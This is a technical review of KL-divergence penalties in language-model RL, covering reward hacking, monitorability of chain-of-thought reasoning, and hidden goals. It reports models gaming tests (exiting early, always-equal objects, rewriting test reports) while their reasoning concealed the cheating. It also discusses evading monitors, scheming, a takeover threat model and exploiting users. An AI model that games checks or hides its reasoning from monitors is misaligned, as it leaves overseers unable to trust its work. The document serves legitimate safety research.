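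They also argue, on weaker grounds, that the 10-nat policy is probably more than 10 nats away from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." But this arithmetic works only for a policy that always goes silent. If the policy went silent in half of its episodes, silence alone would imply a divergence of more than 10 nats only if people did the same in fewer than one in about 1.9 billion conversations. Web text also includes worksheets with blank lines after each speaker's name, so Mixtral may have seen silent transcripts more often than one would expect.

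### Penalties instead of budgets

Several papers from 2026 test KL penalties against *reward hacking*, where a policy earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. They penalize each nat of divergence instead of fixing a total budget, so they test this result only indirectly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge model that scored its answers, with KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every weight. Without each policy's total KL, we can't tell whether the hacking needed only a small divergence or the penalties were too weak to prevent a large one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that a penalty on the size of the training gradient worked better than a KL penalty in several experiments,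 including one where an AI judge graded mathematics.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that when a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, GRPO's KL penalty favours changing only the final answer, because changes throughout the reasoning would add up over many more tokens. The model could then earn the reward by giving the same answer every time, regardless of its reasoning. This argument assumes that different reasoning requires divergence at many tokens, but changing one decisive token can be enough if the reference model would continue the new line of reasoning by itself.

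A KL penalty also preserves the reference model's mix of equally rewarded responses, even if some of them are hacks. Suppose 20% of the reference model's programs solve a problem, 1% pass by gaming the tests, and the rest fail. If every passing program earns the same reward, the ideal policy under a weak penalty nearly always passes, and about 4.8% of its programs (1 in 21) game the tests. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which training with a smaller penalty reduced the share of hacks below the reference level. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 undid that reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

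### How an ideal imitator leaves room for reward-seeking

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues concerns a reference model that imitates a trusted person by Bayesian inference. The model takes a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses about how the person acts. It starts with prior weights and updates them as it observes more actions. Cohen and colleagues study Solomonoff induction, in which the hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate such predictions, and a program of $\ell$ bits has prior weight $2^{-\ell}$. A program that is 10 bits longer than another therefore starts with 1/1,024 of its weight.

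The proof shows that this imitator must keep some weight on reward-seeking, even if the person would never behave that way:

1. Choose an event that has never happened and that a short program can recognise.
2. For every program in the imitator's mixture, construct a second program that behaves identically until the event and then searches for actions with nearly the highest possible reward. The second program is longer by at most $\Delta$ bits, which describe the event, the reward function and the target reward, plus a fixed amount of code to combine them.
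3. Before the event, both programs make the same predictions, so the data cannot favour either. The second program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the first one's weight.
4. When the event happens, reward-seeking programs therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight. The imitator gives every later sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy $\pi$ gives it.
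5. The log-ratio between $\pi$ and the imitator $\xi$ is then at most $\Delta\ln2$ for every sequence, and so is its average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\le\Delta\ln 2.$$

(The theorem as printed divides by $\log 2$, but the proof multiplies by it.) This is the same one-time increase in KL as raising the weight of a rare strategy in a mixture. A policy could copy the imitator exactly until the event, using none of its budget, and switch afterwards. The bound has no term that adds up over later actions. It can depend on the length of the episode if the reward function has to specify that length, but specifying a length of $T$ takes only about $\log_2 T$ bits.

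More training data helps little, because it affects the bound only by changing which events are still unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "action number $T$ has arrived", since there is always some later number with a short description. For instance, $10^{100}$ is far easier to write down than most numbers of its size.

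### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem bounds the KL divergence by a constant, but that constant may be large. If the added code took 100 bytes, or 800 bits, the bound would be 555 nats, and the theorem would not show that a 20-nat budget permits the switch. For an agent that takes a million actions in one continuous lifetime, however, 555 nats is only 0.0006 nats per action. Ordinary language-model training starts each response afresh, so a policy that always made the switch would add the KL divergence again in every response.

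Solomonoff induction also cannot be computed, and the theorem does not establish how much probability a real network gives to reward-seeking after a new kind of event. A network might generalise from ordinary human behaviour and give reward-seeking a much lower probability than the ideal imitator would. Even if a suitable policy exists within the budget, training still has to produce it, and the policy has to detect the event.

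Whether the result is dangerous depends on what the agent must do to get near-maximal reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure its reward permanently by taking control of the system that delivers it. If the reward were highest when the agent did what its designers wanted, the same theorem would be reassuring.

The teacher experiment supports only part of this argument. It shows that a real language model leaves enough probability on a simple, unusual behaviour for a policy to establish it and then continue it with little added KL divergence. However, no unprecedented event triggered the silence, and silence was simple for reasons unrelated to being optimal. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the step from high reward to simplicity, and that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

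### The reference model is not the person it imitates

The theorem relies on a difference between an imitator and the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The imitator can still score well on the usual measure, KL(people ‖ imitator), which can be as low as 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from it, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to a model that is close to people and still be far from people.

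Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL to total variation distance as a constraint. If the reference model gives an action zero probability, any policy with a finite KL from it must also avoid that action, whereas a total variation limit of 0.01 would let the policy take it 1% of the time. They prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-optimal actions become more likely. If the developer fears optimal behaviour, the limit therefore shifts probability toward the actions they want to avoid, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy. However, language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice KL penalizes such actions instead of ruling them out.

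They propose a more cautious imitator. Suppose three plausible models of the trusted person give an action probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and 0. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average them and leave the action possible. The cautious one gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, in this case 0, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask a person for help. If the plausible models include the correct one, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person would. Any KL budget measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person.

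Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. If the plausible models disagree too much, there may be no policy that fits within a small KL budget unless the policy can decline to act. In an earlier paper, Cohen and two colleagues proved that the cubed probability of asking for help has a finite sum over all time, so requests must eventually become rare.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that imitation fails as a constraint when people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another pointed out that people can reward a won chess game even if they would never have found the moves. A third suggested penalising divergence at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation would also have to look normal. This could help by penalising a change of subject or strategy more than a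 change of wording. But by the data-processing inequality, summaries can't diverge more than the transcripts they are made from, which for the silent teacher is 20 nats.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

A policy can also earn a very high average reward within a tiny KL budget if a few responses have enormous scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as a response's true quality plus an error, and show that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL.

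For example, suppose that the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the reference model, for any $t$ above 1. The policy raises the probability of exceeding $t$ to $10/t$, but keeps the relative probabilities the same among responses above $t$ and among the rest. The responses above $t$ then contribute at least 10 to the average reward, which was 1.5 under the reference model. The last column shows the KL of the same change for a light-tailed reward, which exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$.

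| Reward exceeded | Reference probability, heavy tail | New probability | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-2}$ | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-15}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | $10^{-21}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can reach an average reward of 10 with an arbitrarily small KL by using rarer and higher rewards. Reaching the same average requires at least 6.7 nats with the light tail.

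Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. It is catastrophic because a very large increase in reward may bring no improvement at all. If true quality is light-tailed and the KL is near zero, average quality must stay close to the reference model's, so the responses don't become much worse on average either. A user of the policy in the table's last row would almost never notice a difference.

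The reward models tested looked light-tailed. In one test, the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 responses by Llama-7B-Chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Another test searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is a very inefficient use of a KL budget. The search covered only a small fraction of the possible sequences, but the evidence suggests that this failure does not explain reward hacking in those models. The failure cannot occur in its strict form when a program awards only 0 or 1, since such a reward has no tail.

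A KL penalty can fail even when the reward model's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and if quality is light-tailed but has no maximum. They doubt that independence holds in practice. For an example without independence, suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 on responses with quality between -1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher rewards then mostly finds middling responses with large errors, and average quality never rises much above 1.

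### Small changes to many actions

An agent's actions also change the situations it meets later. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulation in which a policy monitors glucose and gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The intended reward is the patient's health, but the measured reward overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step has a small divergence per action, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

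In a simplified version, suppose each insulin dose is drawn independently from a normal distribution, and the trained policy lowers the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. The KL is then 0.005 nats per dose, or 5 nats over 1,000 doses, which is not small. Over those 1,000 doses, the trained policy typically gives so little insulin in total that the reference policy would give less in only about 1 in 1,300 runs.

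When the environment responds to both policies in the same way, its probabilities cancel out of the log-ratio, so the binary bound limits changes in what happens to the patient just as it limits changes in text.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the divergence between *occupancy measures*, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with earlier steps counting more. By the chain rule,

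$$\text{KL of states and actions}=\text{KL of states}+\text{average KL of actions in those states}.$$

The usual penalty covers only the last term. In single-turn RLHF, one can treat the whole response as a single action, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. They differ when a model holds long conversations or uses tools, because its environment then affects which states it reaches.

### A steeper price for rare behaviour

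Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right].$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so chi-squared grows much faster when a rare behaviour becomes common. Raising a behaviour to 50% of responses takes only six times as much KL when it starts at one in a billion as when it starts at one in a hundred, but the minimum chi-squared divergence rises from 24 to 250 million. As KL falls across the policies in the heavy-tail table, chi-squared rises from about $10^5$ to $10^7$ to $10^9$.

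With this penalty they can prove a guarantee. Let $\Delta R$ be the change in average true reward from the reference, $\Delta\tilde R$ the change in average measured reward, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, and $r$ the correlation between them there. With $\chi^2$ measured between the occupancy measures,

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R}\ge\frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

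Suppose the correlation $r$ between the measured and true rewards is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1. If the measured reward rises by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the measured reward rises by only 0.5 standard deviations, the bound is negative and the true reward might fall. Using the bound requires an estimate of $r$, which is difficult to get when nobody can measure the true reward.

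The table shows median true rewards from five training runs in three simulated tasks. Higher is better, and each penalty has its best-performing weight.

| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic control | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| KL on states and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 |
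| Chi-squared on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

In the glucose task, penalising states made the difference between no improvement and most of the possible improvement. Changing from KL to chi-squared mattered much less. In a separate RLHF test, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs. But on the traffic task, penalising states without actions scored −2.18 with chi-squared, worse than the ordinary KL penalty.

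Choosing the best weight by true reward also gives every penalty an advantage that a developer would not have. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on states and actions worked over a wider range of weights, and that wider range matters more in practice than the best score.

### When no penalty weight works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski argue in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (June 2026) that state-based penalties often cannot separate reward hacking from useful learning. The penalty's weight must be low enough that the intended policy beats the reference policy, but high enough that the intended policy also beats a hacking policy. Suppose the reference earns a measured reward of 10, the intended policy earns 14 at a divergence of 2, and the hack earns 30 at a divergence of 3. No weight works in this case, because the intended policy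 beats the reference only if the weight is below 2 and beats the hack only if the weight is above 16.

They checked for such conflicts in four small grid-based simulations. In one, called Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes the measured reward much higher for rocks than for diamonds, although the designers still want diamonds. For each simulation they trained a safe reference policy, an intended policy and a hacking policy, and repeated this ten times. They then calculated whether any weight would rank the intended policy first. The table shows the percentage of the ten repetitions in which such a weight existed, for two ways of randomizing the policies' choices.

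| Random choices and penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional random action, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Occasional random action, root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Probability rises with estimated value, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Probability rises with estimated value, root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

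Opryshko and colleagues did not train policies with these penalties. Training could have found a fourth policy that improved on the reference without hacking, even where no penalty weight ranked the fully trained intended policy first. Their standard is therefore stricter than the one used by Laidlaw and colleagues, who counted any improvement over the reference as progress and achieved an improvement in their own version of the tomato-watering task.

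The two results are compatible, since a state-based penalty can allow a modest safe improvement and still block a large one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that if the reference policy is poor and the measured reward is flawed, a strong penalty keeps the trained policy poor, while a weak one lets it exploit the flaws. Opryshko and colleagues instead screen individual training experiences, rejecting those that would lead to behaviour the learner currently rates as worse. Their method needs no safe reference policy, but it does need some initial data free of hacking.

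## KL penalties and the reasoning a model shows

Developers can use a second model to check a reasoning model's chain of thought (CoT) for misbehaviour. A KL penalty covers these reasoning tokens as well as the answer, so it can change what the second model reads. In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. Models they trained with a KL penalty still learned to cheat on programming tests, but their visible reasoning mentioned the cheating less often than that of models trained without it.

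### Open and silent exploits

Golechha and colleagues chose competitive programming problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time. In their earlier study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), a response earned 4 points if its program passed the tests and 1 point for putting its reasoning between the right tags. A program could pass without solving the problem by exiting with a success code before the tests checked anything, returning an object that Python treats as equal to everything, or adding a file that changes the test report to "passed". The system prompt described these exploits and asked the model not to use them.

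They trained with the DAPO recipe and, in some runs, added GRPO's KL term to the loss. Olmo-3-32b learned to exploit the tests with $\beta$ at both 0 and 0.02. A model judge compared the reasoning in each response with the program and counted the response as *unfaithful* if the two did not match. That covers exploits missing from the reasoning and exploits that the model plans but does not use. Across three random seeds, unfaithful responses were consistently more common with the KL penalty.

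Qwen-2.5-32b already had a high rate of unfaithful responses without a penalty, and the penalty raised it to nearly 100%. Golechha and colleagues suspect that earlier fine-tuning had taught Qwen to write correct solutions to this kind of problem in its reasoning. The March study also found more unfaithful responses with the penalty in a pair of runs with Olmo-7B, although the model exploited the tests about equally often in both. The prompt in those runs told the model to keep its reasoning faithful to its output, but it often worked on a real algorithm in its reasoning and then submitted an exploit.

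### The penalty as a reward on every token

On average, a KL penalty is equivalent to giving each token a small extra reward,

$$-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

The tests run only the program, so the reward for passing them does not depend directly on the reasoning, whereas this extra reward does. Golechha and colleagues relate it to a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which splits a reward into one part for the output and another for the reasoning. The framework predicts unfaithful reasoning when text that scores well on the reasoning part cannot describe the computation needed to score well on the output part. A KL penalty can create such a conflict even if the developer never deliberately rewards or penalises anything in the reasoning.

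Whether it does so depends on whether the model needs to plan the exploit in writing. Suppose a response starts with a plan to exploit the tests with probability $p$, and otherwise with an ordinary attempt at the problem. Let $V_{\text{plan}}$ and $V_{\text{ord}}$ be the chances of passing after each. By the derivative used earlier for a choice between two tokens, the reward of 4 points pushes the model toward planning with strength

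$$4p(1-p)(V_{\text{plan}}-V_{\text{ord}}).$$

If the model can find the exploit only by planning it, $V_{\text{ord}}$ stays below 2% and the reward strongly favours the plan. But if the model has learned to write the exploit whatever its reasoning contains, both chances are close to 100% and the reward no longer favours the plan. The KL term is then the main influence on the reasoning, and pulls it back toward the reference model's usual attempt at the problem. The program still has to contain the exploit to earn the 4 points, so the program's tokens stay changed.

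Without a KL penalty, nothing pulls the reasoning back toward the original model's. Planning presumably becomes common early in training, while it still helps, and then remains common. Qwen's high rate without a penalty suggests that this is not true of every model.

The penalty can have this effect even when it is weak. In these runs it made up roughly 2–3% of the loss, and Golechha and colleagues cite Vassoyan and colleagues for evidence that even 1% can constrain what a model explores. Taken at face value, 4 points at $\beta=0.02$ are worth 200 nats, so the penalty had little chance of preventing the exploit. It could still decide between two responses that both passed the tests. (The real exchange rate is different, because of how GRPO scales rewards and averages KL.)

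### When silence is cheaper

A commenter on the post by Golechha and colleagues proposed comparing the penalised rewards of open and silent exploits directly. Let $C$ be the log-ratio summed over the reasoning tokens of a response, and $A$ the log-ratio summed over its program. If both responses pass the tests, their test rewards cancel, and

$$\text{score}_{\text{silent}}-\text{score}_{\text{open}}=\beta\left[(C_{\text{open}}-C_{\text{silent}})-(A_{\text{silent}}-A_{\text{open}})\right].$$

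The silent exploit scores higher if planning adds more divergence to the reasoning than it saves in the program.

For example, suppose the reference model plans an exploit in 1 of 1,000 responses and carries out the plan half the time. When its reasoning is ordinary, it writes an exploit in 1 of 10,000 responses. For a policy that always exploits the tests, the chain rule splits the total KL as follows.

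| Trained policy | Reasoning (nats) | Program (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always exploits openly | 6.91 | 0.69 | 7.60 |
| always exploits silently | 0.00 | 9.21 | 9.21 |

Exploiting silently keeps the reasoning almost identical to the reference model's, but the total KL divergence is higher because the reference model is very unlikely to write an exploit after an honest attempt at the problem. An exact KL penalty would therefore favour open exploits in this example. If the reference model wrote an exploit after ordinary reasoning once in 500 responses, the total for silent exploits would be 6.2 nats and the penalty would favour them. The ideal policy would keep the reference model's mix of open and silent exploits, which is 83% open in the first case and 20% open in the second.

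So the mechanism proposed by Golechha and colleagues doesn't follow from the exact penalty alone. It may depend on GRPO's token-by-token KL loss, which omits each token's effect on later divergence, as Tang and Munos showed. In the example, such a loss penalizes the planning tokens for their own 6.9 nats but omits the 8.5 nats that leaving out the plan adds to the program's divergence. It could then produce silent exploits even where open ones have a lower total KL. Nobody seems to have tested this, but one could repeat the experiment with the penalty subtracted from the reward, as Shah and colleagues recommend for other reasons.

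Golechha and colleagues measured how much of the KL term came from the reasoning and how much from the program. The divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in one with faithful reasoning. This fits their mechanism but is weak evidence for it, because reasoning that never mentions an exploit will resemble the reference model's reasoning whatever caused the omission. Changing which tokens the penalty covers is a better test.

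### Two remedies

Golechha and colleagues tried this by applying the penalty only to the program. In one sentence of their post, they write that the penalty was only on the reasoning. This is almost certainly a slip, because the heading, the figure caption and the statement of the result all put it on the output, and the run was meant to let the model reason more freely.

This roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning, so the penalty on reasoning tokens seems to cause a good part of the effect. Under the simple mechanism, though, removing that penalty should restore the rate seen with no penalty. With an exact gradient, a penalty on the program alone should even encourage planning, because the same exploit adds much less divergence after a plan (0.69 nats instead of 9.21 in the example), but GRPO's loss gives the planning tokens no credit for this reduction.

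Pressure on the program may also affect the reasoning indirectly. The multi-laboratory paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that a model uses many of the same weights to write its reasoning and its output, so training on one can change the other. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues report experiments on small artificial tasks in which they penalised a model whenever its output mentioned that it had cheated. The model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning too. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that the cheating probably needed little or no reasoning and that there was only one task. The exploits in the AISI experiment were similarly easy. However, a KL penalty on the program differs from a penalty on a particular admission, so this explanation of why the first remedy only half worked remains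 a guess.

The second remedy kept the KL penalty on all tokens and deducted 0.5 points whenever the judge found that the reasoning and the program didn't match. The reasoning became faithful, but the model kept exploiting the tests. At face value, the deduction equals the penalty for 25 nats of KL divergence at $\beta=0.02$, far more than planning adds in the example. The same judge supplied the training signal and measured the result, so a model could learn to write reasoning that satisfies the judge without describing how it chose its program. Golechha and colleagues suggest that optimising for faithfulness might have such side effects.

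### Open reasoning and broader misalignment

Golechha and colleagues then tested the models on behaviour unrelated to programming, such as whether a model would disrupt a system that monitors it or frame a colleague. They expected that a model that reasons openly about exploits might absorb the bad behaviour more deeply. Consistent with this, both models that had reasoned openly gave misaligned answers significantly more often than the model that had exploited silently. One of the two was trained without a KL penalty and the other with both a penalty and the deduction for unfaithfulness, so the lack of a penalty can't be the whole explanation.

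If the result holds, training that makes exploits easier to see in the reasoning might also make them generalise more. A model that repeatedly writes out a decision to break the rules may be practising something broader than a silent model, which may just memorise three tricks. But the tests may also miss misalignment in silent models. Golechha and colleagues warn in their March study that misalignment is harder to detect in a model with unfaithful reasoning, because it doesn't openly reason about its goals.

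The March results also don't show a consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and misalignment. Olmo-7B had much more unfaithful reasoning with the penalty, but its average misalignment rate was 4.3%, compared with 4.0% without it. Olmo-32B without a penalty averaged 6.4%, mostly because it framed a colleague in 27% of tests. Whether exploiting tests reflects a changed goal is a separate question.

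### Whether this happens in larger training runs

The experiment made silent exploitation easy. There were only three exploits, each worked on every problem, and the prompt explained them, so the model didn't have to discover them. Golechha and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models find it harder to evade monitoring when a task forces them to reason in writing. To see how often real exploits would require written reasoning, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini several environments with known exploits and asked them to find the exploits without reasoning. The models almost always found them, though safety training would usually stop the models from using them.

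The measurements also depend heavily on the judge, and Golechha and colleagues report no check of its verdicts against human labels. Vague or indirect descriptions of an exploit can be hard to recognize. Transcripts also show that the GPT-OSS models had learned to write two separate reasoning traces, one after the other, and described the exploit in only one, which further complicates judging. The judge's errors could create the main result only if they differed between runs with and without the penalty, but they could easily distort its size.

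Silent exploitation can also occur without a KL penalty. In the March study, after training on synthetic documents about the exploits in a pipeline that set $\beta$ to 0, Olmo-32B also exploited the tests without mentioning it. These runs deserve limited weight because they came from a configuration mistake and their reasoning was checked only by searching for words related to exploits. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used GRPO to train a one-billion-parameter model to silently use answer hints in multiple-choice questions. It scored 98% with hints and 38% without, and its reasoning never mentioned them. They trained for this behaviour deliberately, so the result shows that a model can learn it, but not how often it arises by accident.

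It is also unclear how many leading laboratories still use a KL penalty, because the training details of the strongest models are mostly secret. Other methods can put similar pressure on reasoning, including on-policy distillation, the kind of teacher-matching that Fu and colleagues used for safety training. Golechha and colleagues argue that a company that says it does not optimise the chain of thought should therefore disclose any training terms that put this kind of pressure on it.

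Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI found it had accidentally let some graders see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, including in 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to the review, if the grader lowered the reward only in the rare cases where the reasoning mentioned a misaligned goal, the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals without changing its overall monitorability score. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this was unlikely.

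### What models can do without writing it down

The proposed mechanism applies to more exploits as models can do more without written reasoning, and that ability grew quickly in 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which AISI published in December, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models in the test had reached about 6 minutes at most.

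Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In the KL experiment, however, training produced the omission without the prompt asking for it.

Silent cheating also appears in leading models. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI put five of them through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated. Their reasoning often did not discuss the cheating, and some models wrote almost nothing before the step where they cheated. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. These results can't show whether a KL penalty contributed, because AISI did not vary the models' training.

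A model's architecture and efforts to save computation may affect how well its reasoning can be monitored more than any penalty does. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and can do many more tasks without a chain of thought. It also cites press reports, which OpenAI has not fully confirmed, that the model passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, which would let it do more reasoning before writing each token. According to the Russian business publication Инк, an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra attributes the decline to greater capability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. In some of the study's tests, models with more control over what they wrote were no better at evading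 a monitor.

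## Whether a small divergence can hide a change of goals

A model that exploits programming tests may have learned only a few tricks, or it may now do whatever it expects a grader to reward. The two kinds of model could write the same programs during training but behave very differently in a new situation. KL divergence distinguishes them only on prompts where their outputs would differ, so a small divergence can hide a change of goals. It is less clear how often training produces such a change. KL penalties prevent some broad changes in behaviour.

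### Outputs, strategies and goals

An *output* is the text a model writes. A *strategy* is a recognisable approach to a task, such as solving a problem or gaming its tests, that shapes many later tokens. A *goal* is what a model's choices promote across different situations. One strategy can serve several goals, since a model may write careful code because users want it or because careful code scores well. A model with a single goal, such as high scores, might also use several strategies, solving the easy problems and gaming the tests on the hard ones.

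A model can have a goal in this sense whether or not it feels anything. But identifying the goal takes evidence from several situations, including some in which the possible goals would lead to different choices.

Here are four invented changes, with the KL divergence each would produce:

| Change in the trained model | Total KL from the reference | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| At 50 points in each response, it always uses one of two phrasings that the reference uses equally often | 34.7 nats | output |
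| Its first word adopts a persona that the reference adopts once in 1,000 responses | 6.9 nats, all at the first word | strategy, perhaps goal |
| On a cue found in one prompt in 100,000, it gives a response that the reference would give once in a million | 13.8 nats on the cue, 0.00014 averaged over prompts | strategy on the cue, perhaps goal |
| It helps users because the grader rewards help, where the reference helped for the users' sake | 0 | goal |

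The restyled model has by far the largest average divergence and the least important change. How much the persona matters depends largely on what the model does after the opening. A model that opens every response as a pirate may still give the same advice, while one that opens as a swindler may also cheat at tasks that training never included. How much the cue matters also depends on the behavior it triggers. A model that prints a fixed insult when it sees the cue has a narrow habit, but one that works against the user by any available means has a goal that it pursues only when the cue is present.

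*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the last case. An intent-aligned model does what its developer intends, while a *reward-seeker* does what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer intends, the two models behave identically.

If two models gave the same probabilities on every possible prompt, they would make the same choices everywhere and so have the same goal by the definition above. They could still have different weights and respond differently to further training.

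### An argument in five premises

The worry about hidden goals rests on five premises:

1. The reference model gives the undesired strategy an appreciable probability.
2. Training raises that probability at a decision point.
3. Later tokens follow from that choice, so they add little divergence.
4. The reported average does not show the change.
5. The selected strategy expresses a goal that carries over to new situations.

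The first four premises together describe a hidden change of strategy, and all four were true of the hasty strategy in the earlier example. Concluding that the goal changed also requires the fifth premise, which has the least evidence.

### How improbable a hidden strategy is

A model is *scheming* if it behaves well under observation so that it can pursue another goal later. A coherent scheming strategy may be so improbable under the reference model that a realistic KL budget excludes it. For example, if the strategy requires 100 particular choices, and the reference model makes each of them 10% of the time whatever came before, then always following the strategy would require a KL divergence of 230 nats. A budget of 5 nats would allow the strategy in at most 2.2% of responses, and a budget of 66 nats in at most 29%.

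A small KL divergence gives substantial protection against a strategy that the reference model would keep abandoning, because the fine-tuned model would have to diverge repeatedly to maintain it. The protection is much weaker if the strategy is typical of a familiar character. Fiction contains many deceptive machines, and a model that has begun to write as one of them may continue with little further divergence.

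The objection also assumes that scheming changes the output. While a schemer behaves well, its answers can match those of an honest model and add no divergence. Its written reasoning might differ, but the June 2026 experiments by Golechha and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty can help prevent that. How unlikely scheming is matters mainly on prompts where the model acts on its hidden goal, and training may never include those prompts.

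A strategy also has to appear during training before reinforcement learning can reward it. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models of up to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. Half of the users preferred harmful encouragement, such as encouragement to drink, and the prompts contained clues to which users these were. In a therapy setting, the larger chat models mostly learned safe ways to please them. Two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had no safety training, learned to exploit these users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that safety training gives a model a "safety buffer", because on-policy training reinforces only what the model already writes. The buffer did not work in two other settings, general advice and politics, where larger models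 exploited users more.

It was also hard to tell in advance which models would turn harmful. Three of the Qwen1.5 models started with no measured tendency to treat the two groups of users differently, and one of them ended up exploiting users more than the two smallest models in the family did. Eshuijs and colleagues sampled 100 responses from each model before training. If a model gives a particular harmful response once in 1,000 tries, 100 samples will miss it 90% of the time. Each training run generated about 1,500 responses to the exploitable users, which gives a 78% chance of producing that response at least once.

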